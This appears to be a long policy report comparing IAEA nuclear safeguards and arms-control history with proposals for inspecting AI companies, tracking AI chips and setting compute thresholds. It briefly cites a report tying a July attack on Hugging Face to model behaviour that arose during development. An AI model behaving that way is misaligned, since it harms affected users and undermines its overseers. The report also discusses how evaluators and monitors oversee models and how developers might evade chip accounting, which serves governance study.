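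| Kind of plant | Ceiling in inspector-days a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | 50 for one power reactor |
| Plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more | 949 for a plant handling 1,000 kilograms of plutonium |
| Other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E | 280 for a factory handling 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 percent |

In the last example, E is 500,000 × 0.03², or 450 effective kilograms, and 0.4 × 450 adds 180 days to the basic 100. The second formula favors large plants because it uses a square root, so a plutonium plant that becomes four times bigger only doubles its ceiling. The IAEA can pool the days for all plants of one kind in a country and use some of those days for unannounced visits.

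The IAEA's member states, rather than companies, paid for its inspectors through the agency's budget. Despite the limits, the agency could demand a special inspection if routine visits did not give it enough information. Myron Kratzer of the AEC wrote in the same collection that any finding had to be based on an independent check rather than a government's word, but he admitted that the system was not foolproof. After Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981, critics asked whether safeguards would have detected misuse of the reactor in time, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997).

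West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the NPT together on 2 May 1975, almost seven years after it opened for signature. Japan followed on 8 June 1976. These dates fit Ungerer's view that failure in the committee would have made ratification difficult or impossible in some countries. But the industrial compromise may not have been enough by itself, since Japanese politicians had also argued over whether to give up a future nuclear option.

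### Customers outside the treaty

Companies could accept inspectors at home and still want to sell to countries that had refused the treaty. Canada had supplied the reactor behind India's test of 18 May 1974 as aid, not as a commercial sale, and the test mostly exposed the weakness of an unverified promise. But the test also led governments to examine their companies' exports more closely.

On 27 June 1975, eight weeks after ratifying the NPT, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, together with technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, in a deal worth more than $4 billion. Brazil was not a member of the treaty, but the sale was legal because IAEA safeguards would cover everything West Germany supplied. The United States, which would not export enrichment or reprocessing plants, could not persuade West Germany to cancel the deal.

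In *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976), President Gerald Ford recalled his concern in 1974 that some suppliers were ready to loosen their export conditions "in order to achieve competitive advantage". The United States was the largest exporter, and its companies would benefit if other suppliers had to tighten their conditions. But France was selling plants that separate plutonium to South Korea and Pakistan. By 1976 American pressure had stopped the South Korean purchase and similar plans in Taiwan. Pakistan kept trying to get a plant even after losing American aid.

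In 1975 the main exporters, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their common rules, published in 1978, required a buyer to promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought and guard the material against theft. Suppliers would "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Common rules helped because an exporter that insisted on these conditions no longer had to lose orders to one that didn't. But the rules came after the German sale and did not forbid another like it. West Germany and France separately announced that they would stop exporting reprocessing plants.

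One country's stricter rules could still drive customers to other suppliers. The United States kept sending fuel to Tarapur after India's test, but in 1978 Congress required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. Brazil completed only one of the German reactors, about 25 years after the deal. The German enrichment process proved uneconomic, so cost limited the damage at least as much as restraint did.

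### When the product is the danger

This history disproves the general claim that profit-seeking companies make international inspection impossible. Siemens and its Japanese counterparts had trade secrets, foreign competitors and governments willing to argue for them, and inspectors still came to their industry's plants. But it doesn't show that concerns about commercial secrecy are always overcome. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the United States rejected a method of verifying it because of concerns about proprietary information.

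Nuclear companies had less to lose from inspection than AI companies do, because they were not selling what the inspectors were looking for. A fuel manufacturer that proved it still had all its plutonium gave up nothing it wanted to sell. But an AI model's ability to find flaws in software, which makes it valuable to programmers, also makes it dangerous if attackers use it. If inspectors find a dangerous ability in a model, the company may have to delay or weaken its main product.

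Imai's closed blocks would also be hard to copy. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how the plant makes it, but judging a model's risks may require seeing how the company trains and uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behavior behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because that behavior began much earlier in development. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo does such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the July attack supports it. The evidence evaluators need therefore overlaps with the secrets companies most want to keep.

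The US government also has less leverage over AI companies than it had over reactor companies, which needed its licenses, enriched uranium and help with insurance. No federal agency licenses the training of AI models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A government that had to answer for a company's model would have a reason to supervise that company. Vermeer thinks that governing any major technology requires cooperation between governments and companies, and that rules work better when officials plan for that cooperation from the start.

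### Evaluators by invitation

Leading AI companies have been more welcoming to outside scrutiny than the nuclear industry was in 1967. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A company can want such rules because they also bind its competitors, which is why nuclear exporters wanted common rules. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to win regulations that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

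The US government chose a voluntary arrangement with no enforcement mechanism. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and let an independent committee of its board review the results. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027.

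Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that it has begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make everything public because some information would help attackers and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors similarly see confidential information and outsiders get the inspectors' conclusions.

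Altman promised that OpenAI would match that access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. In October OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees may now be less willing to talk frankly to evaluators.

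Whether evaluators may have financial ties to the AI companies they evaluate is also unsettled. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one who does significant other business with an AI company should evaluate it.

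| | Nuclear inspection under INFCIRC/153 | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors | The IAEA, though a state can refuse individuals | Each company |
| Who pays them | The IAEA's member states | No common rule; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| What they can see | Agreed points, with special inspections if needed | Whatever each company agrees to |
| What follows a refusal | The IAEA can report the state to the Security Council | The accord sets no penalty |

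An AI agreement could borrow many of the measures in the nuclear column. Governments could pay evaluators from a common fund, bind them to secrecy and let a company reject a particular evaluator but not the inspection itself. They would find it harder to keep competitors who escape inspection from gaining an advantage. All six signatories of the White House accord are American, and a company that reveals its training methods to foreign inspectors will want its Chinese rivals to do the same. In 1967 the United States could answer the German complaint by opening its civilian plants to inspection, because its weapons plants were separate and stayed closed. With AI, Washington and Beijing would have to admit inspectors to the companies that build their most advanced systems, some of which they may also want for military use.

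## How inspectors count nuclear material, and whether AI chips could be counted

The inspectors the nuclear industry agreed to admit in the 1970s work much like auditors. They compare a country's records with the material in its plants, because anything missing may be going into a bomb. Several researchers have proposed auditing AI chips in a similar way. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but inspectors could conclude less from the count.

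### From declaration to evaluation

An NPT member without nuclear weapons first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and gives the IAEA the floor plans. Inspectors check each facility against its plans during construction and afterwards, which makes it harder to hide a room or an exit. Operators record the material entering and leaving each area of a plant, and periodically measure all the material on hand.

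Inspectors test these accounts mostly by simple means, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They count items, read serial numbers, and tip cans to feel whether they are full. They also use radiation detectors and send some samples to a laboratory. Because they don't have time to measure every container precisely, they take quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch a thief who has emptied a few, and precise measurements of a random sample of containers to catch one who has taken a little from many.

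Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If a seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody near the container, inspectors can rely on the last measurement without repeating it. The seals carry marks that are hard to copy, and inspectors check their own equipment for tampering.

IAEA analysts then compare the inspectors' results with the state's reports and match each recorded shipment with a receipt at its destination. If they find a discrepancy, the agency asks for an explanation, measures again or requests a special inspection. It can report a serious case to the UN Security Council, but, as Wasil and colleagues point out, only the Council can impose sanctions.

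Declarations are useful even if a government lies in them, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. When the IAEA investigated a suspected secret reactor in Syria, it asked about large purchases of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.

IAEA verification is fairly cheap for a worldwide system. Baker puts its 2022 budget at about $150 million, and the agency carried out roughly 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020.

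### How much material matters

The model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s required the IAEA to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material in good time, but it did not define a significant quantity or specify how quickly diversion had to be detected. The agency asked a group of technical experts to do both, and they proposed numbers in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

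A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The table lists the IAEA's current values and the traditional detection goals, which depend on how fast a state with everything else ready could turn each material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
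|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

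The experts also set a goal that inspectors detect the loss of a significant quantity 90 to 95 percent of the time, and raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time when nothing is missing. Critics think the significant quantities are set too high, and that a skilled designer could build a bomb with an eighth to a half as much material.

### The balance at a plutonium plant

To check a plant's accounts, inspectors work out how much material should be there and subtract what they find:

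unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a power reactor, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count. If one is missing, somebody has made a mistake or taken it. A reprocessing plant is harder to audit because it dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which then moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid and ends up as a powder. Some of the plutonium sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste, and no instrument can measure the rest exactly.

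Suppose such a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 560 at the end. The unaccounted material is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560, or 40 kilograms, which is five significant quantities. But the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent at reprocessing plants. Here that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the missing 40 may be measurement error.

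Inspectors could ignore small discrepancies and raise an alarm only for large ones. If the error has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, they must set the alarm at about 132 kilograms to keep false alarms down to 5 percent. A theft would then have to reach about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, to set off the alarm 95 percent of the time. A theft of 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, would set it off about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing is missing.

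These figures are close to those for a real plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a detection limit of 246 kilograms for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, as Lyman (2005) recounts in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* In the example, doing a balance every month with the same 1 percent uncertainty would lower the limit to about 22 kilograms. But operators would have to stop the plant twelve times a year or measure plutonium as it moved through the pipes, and a thief could still avoid detection by taking a little each month.

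Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the plutonium industry, collected cases in which facilities could not account for all their nuclear material. At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, the unaccounted-for plutonium had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator said it was dust stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments measured that dust only to within about 15 percent, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until an American campaign group publicized the dispute. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and in 1996 announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unexplained.

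In 2005, staff at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, discovered a leak of liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The first warning came from the plant's nuclear material accounts, because several safety instruments had failed. This shows the value of nuclear accounting, but the leak had been going on for eight months by then, and the IAEA's goal is to detect missing separated plutonium within one month.

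Inspectors at such plants therefore rely on cameras, seals and floor plans as well as the material balance. Baker found no known case of a state removing a significant quantity from a plant under full NPT safeguards. Inspection may have deterred governments from trying, but those that wanted a bomb could also build a plant in secret.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq had joined the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected the sites Iraq declared. At Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, inspectors checked reactor fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the site. Iraq also built secret plants elsewhere and came close to making a weapon. Inspectors uncovered the program only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them powers far beyond their usual ones.

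Iraq's agreement with the IAEA required the country to declare all its nuclear material. The agency could in principle ask for a special inspection anywhere, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation, and it had few ways to get any. It did not use satellite images until the 1990s. The accounts for the declared sites could be accurate while the weapons program went on nearby. After invading Kuwait, Iraq did plan to take uranium from an inspected reactor, but it dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

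The IAEA responded in 1993 with a program to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a template for a second agreement that a country signs on top of its ordinary one. A country with an Additional Protocol accepts several new duties:

- It reports on all the buildings at a nuclear site, on uranium mines, on factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.
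- It lets inspectors visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site.
- It lets them take samples almost anywhere else in the country. They wipe a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium.

Countries do not have to sign an Additional Protocol, and many have not. According to figures from the early 2020s reported by Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project of Hiroshima Prefecture, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. It was still checking whether 60 others had undeclared material. For 45 countries with ordinary safeguards but no Additional Protocol, it concluded only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

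Even with a protocol, inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they have to know where to look. Besides Iraq, Baker counts three countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites, and in each case it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. The intelligence agencies still needed the inspectors, because other governments may dismiss an American or Israeli accusation as propaganda but find it harder to dismiss uranium particles that international inspectors have collected.

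### Chips in place of uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares making chips to mining uranium, and training a model to enriching it. Uranium and chips are both physical goods that take expensive factories to produce, and sellers can refuse to supply them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, usually in one large data center that needs a lot of power.

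Baker worked out how inspectors could account for such chips. He offered the scheme to show that methods already familiar from nuclear inspection would be enough, not to propose a policy. Each advanced chip would carry a unique identifier, and governments would report each one's location. They could keep chips only in factories, data centers, stores and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

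| Step | Nuclear material | AI chips in Baker's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Facilities, floor plans and stocks | The same, plus the machines that make chips |
| Inventory | Counting, weighing, radiation detectors and laboratory samples | Counting, and checking a random sample of identifiers |
| Seals and cameras | On stored material | Cameras in data centers, stores and vehicles, and monitors at factory exits |
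| Disposal | Safeguards end when nobody can recover the material | Inspectors watch the destruction of old chips |
| Search for secret sites | Satellites, tips and swipe samples | Satellites, tips and records of equipment purchases |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one. If a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and ships out 5,000, it should end with 115,000. If inspectors find only 114,000, then 1,000 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the shortfall. Each chip must have an identifier that is hard to forge, or an operator could replace missing chips with cheap substitutes.

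The number of sites also looks manageable. When Baker wrote in 2023, estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and only some held advanced AI chips. He calculated that inspecting them would be less than ten times the burden of nuclear inspection, measured by the number of visits and the disruption to facilities. The industry has grown much larger since then, but he expected the economy, and therefore the money available for inspections, to grow with it.

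Governments might hesitate to reveal where their data centers are. Baker answers that nearly all countries have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear missiles were. This is a strong reply about locations, but a weaker one about what inspectors might see inside.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Iraq's lesson applies even more strongly to chips. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so detectors at a port can pick up a smuggled shipment, and a swipe sample can reveal work that ended long ago. Chips give off nothing distinctive, so inspectors who entered an empty building could not tell from a swipe sample whether 5,000 chips had been running there the month before.

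Inspectors would also start without a reliable count of the chips each owner already has. Companies have sold large numbers of advanced chips without recording where each one went, and smugglers have reportedly moved many into China. Without an opening count, inspectors can't tell whether any chips are missing. They could get a good estimate of the total from the sales records of the few manufacturers, but those records would be a poor guide to who has the chips now. The problem should shrink as old chips wear out or become too slow to be worth running, though until then better algorithms will let their owners do more with them.

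New chips are much easier to follow. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip before it leaves the factory. Anyone who wanted a secret supply would have to divert chips from a monitored factory or build another one. Baker proposes tracking sales of chip-making machines and materials to detect new factories. Export controls work against this advantage in the long run. Sastry and colleagues note that American restrictions give other countries a reason to develop a supply chain without American parts, and the factories in that chain might not admit inspectors.

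A developer could also spread a training run over several sites so that none looked unusual from outside. Developers have preferred to keep the chips together because chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and long distances slow them down. Spreading them out would help a cheat avoid detection through satellite images and power-company records, but it would help less against a register, because inspectors would still have a location for each chip.

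### A chip in its rack

Even a complete register of chips would leave a gap that has no real counterpart in nuclear accounting. Plutonium still in its sealed can is not in a bomb, but a chip still in its rack may already have been used to train a forbidden model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is inexact here. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant.

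Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure the enrichment of the uranium it produces. At a data center, they would need some record of what the chips had computed, which companies and governments want to keep private. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought that, with the techniques then available, monitoring workloads was probably too intrusive for an international agreement.

The chips or their software might be able to confirm that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else. Nuclear experts have worked on a similar device for inspecting warheads, called an information barrier, which lets inspectors confirm that a country is complying without seeing the weapon's design. Baker's optimism depends on somebody developing a secure and affordable equivalent for AI. Without it, his register would show how much computing a country could do, but not which computations it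 had run.

The proposals have since become more detailed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out eleven measures for stopping large training runs, including a global chip register, limits on chip production, and caps built into the chips. They are campaigning for a "pause button" for AI, and one of them works for PauseAI, a group that wants such a pause, but they concede that some measures, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

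Sastry and colleagues recommend trying such methods on a small scale first, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. Baker similarly suggests starting with an incomplete system that is easy to extend. Nuclear inspection grew that way, from research reactors to every declared plant. But its worst gap, the lack of inspections at undeclared sites, remained until a country nearly got a bomb by exploiting it, so an AI agency would benefit from having the right to visit such sites from the beginning.

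### A limit that shrinks

An agreement on training would need a rule about size, which most proposals measure by the total number of calculations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP get closer scrutiny. Officials can apply such a rule before anyone knows what a model can do, whereas they can test its abilities only after training has begun.

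The threshold can be converted into a number of chips. Suppose an agreement bans unlicensed training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A run of that size would take one chip 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need about 29,000 chips.

Better algorithms reduce that number. If they become three times as efficient each year, the same model needs a ninth as many chips two years later, or about 3,200. The table follows this example for three years, with each chip and its cooling drawing 1.4 kilowatts. The last column gives the number of identifiers inspectors must check at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing, if a developer has secretly taken the chips it needs from a declared stock of one million.

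| Years later | FLOP needed for the same model | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Identifiers to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | 100 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9,600 | 14 megawatts | 310 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 930 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts | 2,800 |

At first, inspectors need to check only about 100 chips out of a million, and the secret data center uses as much power as a small town. After three years, they must check 28 times as many, and the training run fits in an ordinary commercial building and falls below the European threshold. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed, and a developer willing to wait 300 days instead of 100 could use a third as many.

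The amount of material needed for a bomb shows no such trend, because it is set by the physics of a chain reaction. The IAEA still uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its significant quantity, decades after the experts proposed their numbers. Critics who want to cut that to a half or an eighth are proposing a one-time correction. If the plutonium needed had fallen threefold every year, 8 kilograms would have shrunk to about a seventh of a gram within a decade, too little for any inspector to track. Centrifuges did make enrichment easier, but a bomb still took kilograms of material.

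How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. If it is meant to slow the leaders, the threshold can stay fixed, because they will want far more computing than everyone else. If a model with certain abilities is dangerous in anyone's hands, a fixed threshold only delays the danger. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and think controls on computing can influence when dangerous abilities spread and who gets them first. They think governments should use the delay to prepare defenses. They also warn that some specialized models are dangerous even though they need little computing.

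Regulators could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less computing. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law. But each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection, and Sastry and colleagues want to leave small-scale computing alone to protect privacy. At some point, dangerous training runs would be too small to separate from harmless ones.

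An international agreement would probably be slower to change than a European regulation. The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol six years after the exposure of Iraq's program, and each country then had to decide whether to sign. If the computing needed for a given model falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 729 in six years. A treaty that required ratification for every change to its threshold could not keep up, so its members would have to let a technical body make the changes.

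## The two decades from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments might be able to control AI but take too long to do so. After Hiroshima, they took almost 12 years to set up the IAEA, 18 to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty and nearly 23 to sign the NPT, which entered into force more than 24 years after the bombing. AI may change a great deal in far less time.

### When the talks began

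The table divides each delay at the point when governments began negotiating something like the final agreement. That point is Eisenhower's speech for the IAEA, the opening of the Geneva talks for the test ban, and the first American draft for the NPT.

| Agreement | Talks began | Wait after Hiroshima | From then until it took effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | 8 years 4 months | 3 years 7 months | Just under 12 years |
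| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 13 years 3 months | 4 years 11 months | 18 years 2 months |
| NPT | August 1965 | 20 years | 4 years 7 months | 24 years 7 months |

In each case, 70 to 80 percent of the time had passed before the talks began. Other starting dates are defensible, since the Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955 and Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. But the Arms Control Association describes the superpowers' proposals of the early 1950s mainly as attempts to score propaganda points. When the Western powers proposed a disarmament plan in 1951, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, told the United Nations, "I laughed all night", according to a chronology in Time.

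The next table shows how the weapons changed meanwhile. It counts a country as nuclear-armed from its first test, using dates from Kile and Kristensen's work for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. This leaves out Israel, which had probably assembled its first bombs by 1967 without a known test. The warhead totals are rounded estimates for the end of each year, and long-range missiles are those that could reach one superpower from the other's territory.

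| | 1945 | July 1957: IAEA founded | August 1963: test ban signed | July 1968: NPT signed | March 1970: NPT in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Warheads | 2 | 6,000 | 33,000 | 39,000 | 38,000 |
| Countries that had tested a hydrogen bomb | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Long-range missiles | None | None in service | Several hundred, mostly American | Nearly 2,000 | More than 2,000 |

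The NPT limited the number of nuclear-armed countries, which grew slowly, but none of the three agreements limited the number of warheads, which grew enormously. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built about 97 percent of all warheads ever made.

### Why governments waited

A government that is behind in an arms race has good reason to put off an agreement, as Stalin did in 1946 and France and China did when they refused the test ban. The countries that were ahead also wanted to finish their tests first, and gave up atmospheric testing only after their largest series.

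Alliances also delayed agreement. West Germany joined NATO only in 1955, and the dispute over its share of NATO's nuclear weapons later held up the NPT. Until early 1959, Western governments also tied a test ban to a much wider disarmament agreement, so a dispute over any other part of that agreement could delay the ban.

The remaining causes were practical. Seismology was poorly developed in 1958, and the IAEA needed years to write rules for large reactors. Governments could have dealt with both problems earlier. The United States could have paid for its seismic research in 1950 instead of waiting until the talks had exposed how little anyone knew. Governments could likewise develop ways of checking AI chips and computations now, before any of them has agreed to let inspectors use them. That would not make a country that is behind any more willing to stop, but it would save time if the politics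 changed suddenly, as they did after October 1962.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow the year before, and to make up for the small number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. On 16 October Kennedy saw U-2 spy plane photographs of the missile sites. His military chiefs wanted air strikes and an invasion. He chose a naval blockade, announced it on 22 October and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles.

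The worst day was 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval and killed its pilot. American destroyer crews, unaware that a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. One member of the submarine's crew later said that the captain had ordered the torpedo made ready and that another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down, though accounts differ.

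The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons, as the essay in Minval recounts. The pilot had been near the North Pole collecting radioactive debris from Soviet nuclear tests, so the testing that diplomats were trying to stop had contributed to the danger.

American officers were also planning an invasion without knowing how many nuclear weapons were in Cuba. Besides the missiles aimed at American cities, Soviet troops had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons, some of which they could have fired at a landing force.

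On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### Nine months later

Negotiators in Moscow initialed the test ban on 25 July 1963, about nine months after the crisis and less than two weeks after the last round of talks began. Ministers signed the treaty 21 days after that round opened, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. The Americans in Moscow had expected the talks to take longer. In the State Department's *329. Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, sent during the first week, they predicted "some long arguments" because Khrushchev might hold up the ban to get a non-aggression pact.

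The crisis made both leaders more willing to settle, but they could finish so quickly only because negotiators had already spent almost five years learning what each side would refuse and had drafted a partial ban. Hiroshima had been a greater shock, but the talks that followed it failed, and in 1946 the two sides had no tested draft to fall back on.

### How fast AI is changing

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is one half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this time describes how hard a task is, and the agent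 usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

The horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives "roughly every four months." The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 percent success, but it uses METR's measure, so its figure is not independent confirmation. The doubling time also depends on the period measured. In January, METR (2026) calculated about three months since 2024 and about seven since 2019, though it corrected a mistake in its method that March.

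The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. METR now calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis under different assumptions about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

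Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work, since they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One required models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures on its own use of AI to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could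 complete grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The figures cover only a few months at one company, but they are evidence about the kind of work that matters most.

A study inside another company suggests the opposite. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was improving there roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can't check their conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

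### Two doublings or eleven

The delays in the nuclear case can be expressed as doublings of the time horizon. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would double about twice (9 ÷ 4) in the nine months between the Cuban crisis and the test ban, and about eleven times in the 43 months between Eisenhower's speech and the founding of the IAEA. The table gives the corresponding numbers for the faster and slower trends.

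| Doubling time | In 9 months | In 43 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 doublings, or 8 times | 14.3 doublings, or 21,000 times |
| 4 months | 2.3 doublings, or 5 times | 10.8 doublings, or 1,700 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 doublings, or 2.4 times | 6.1 doublings, or 71 times |

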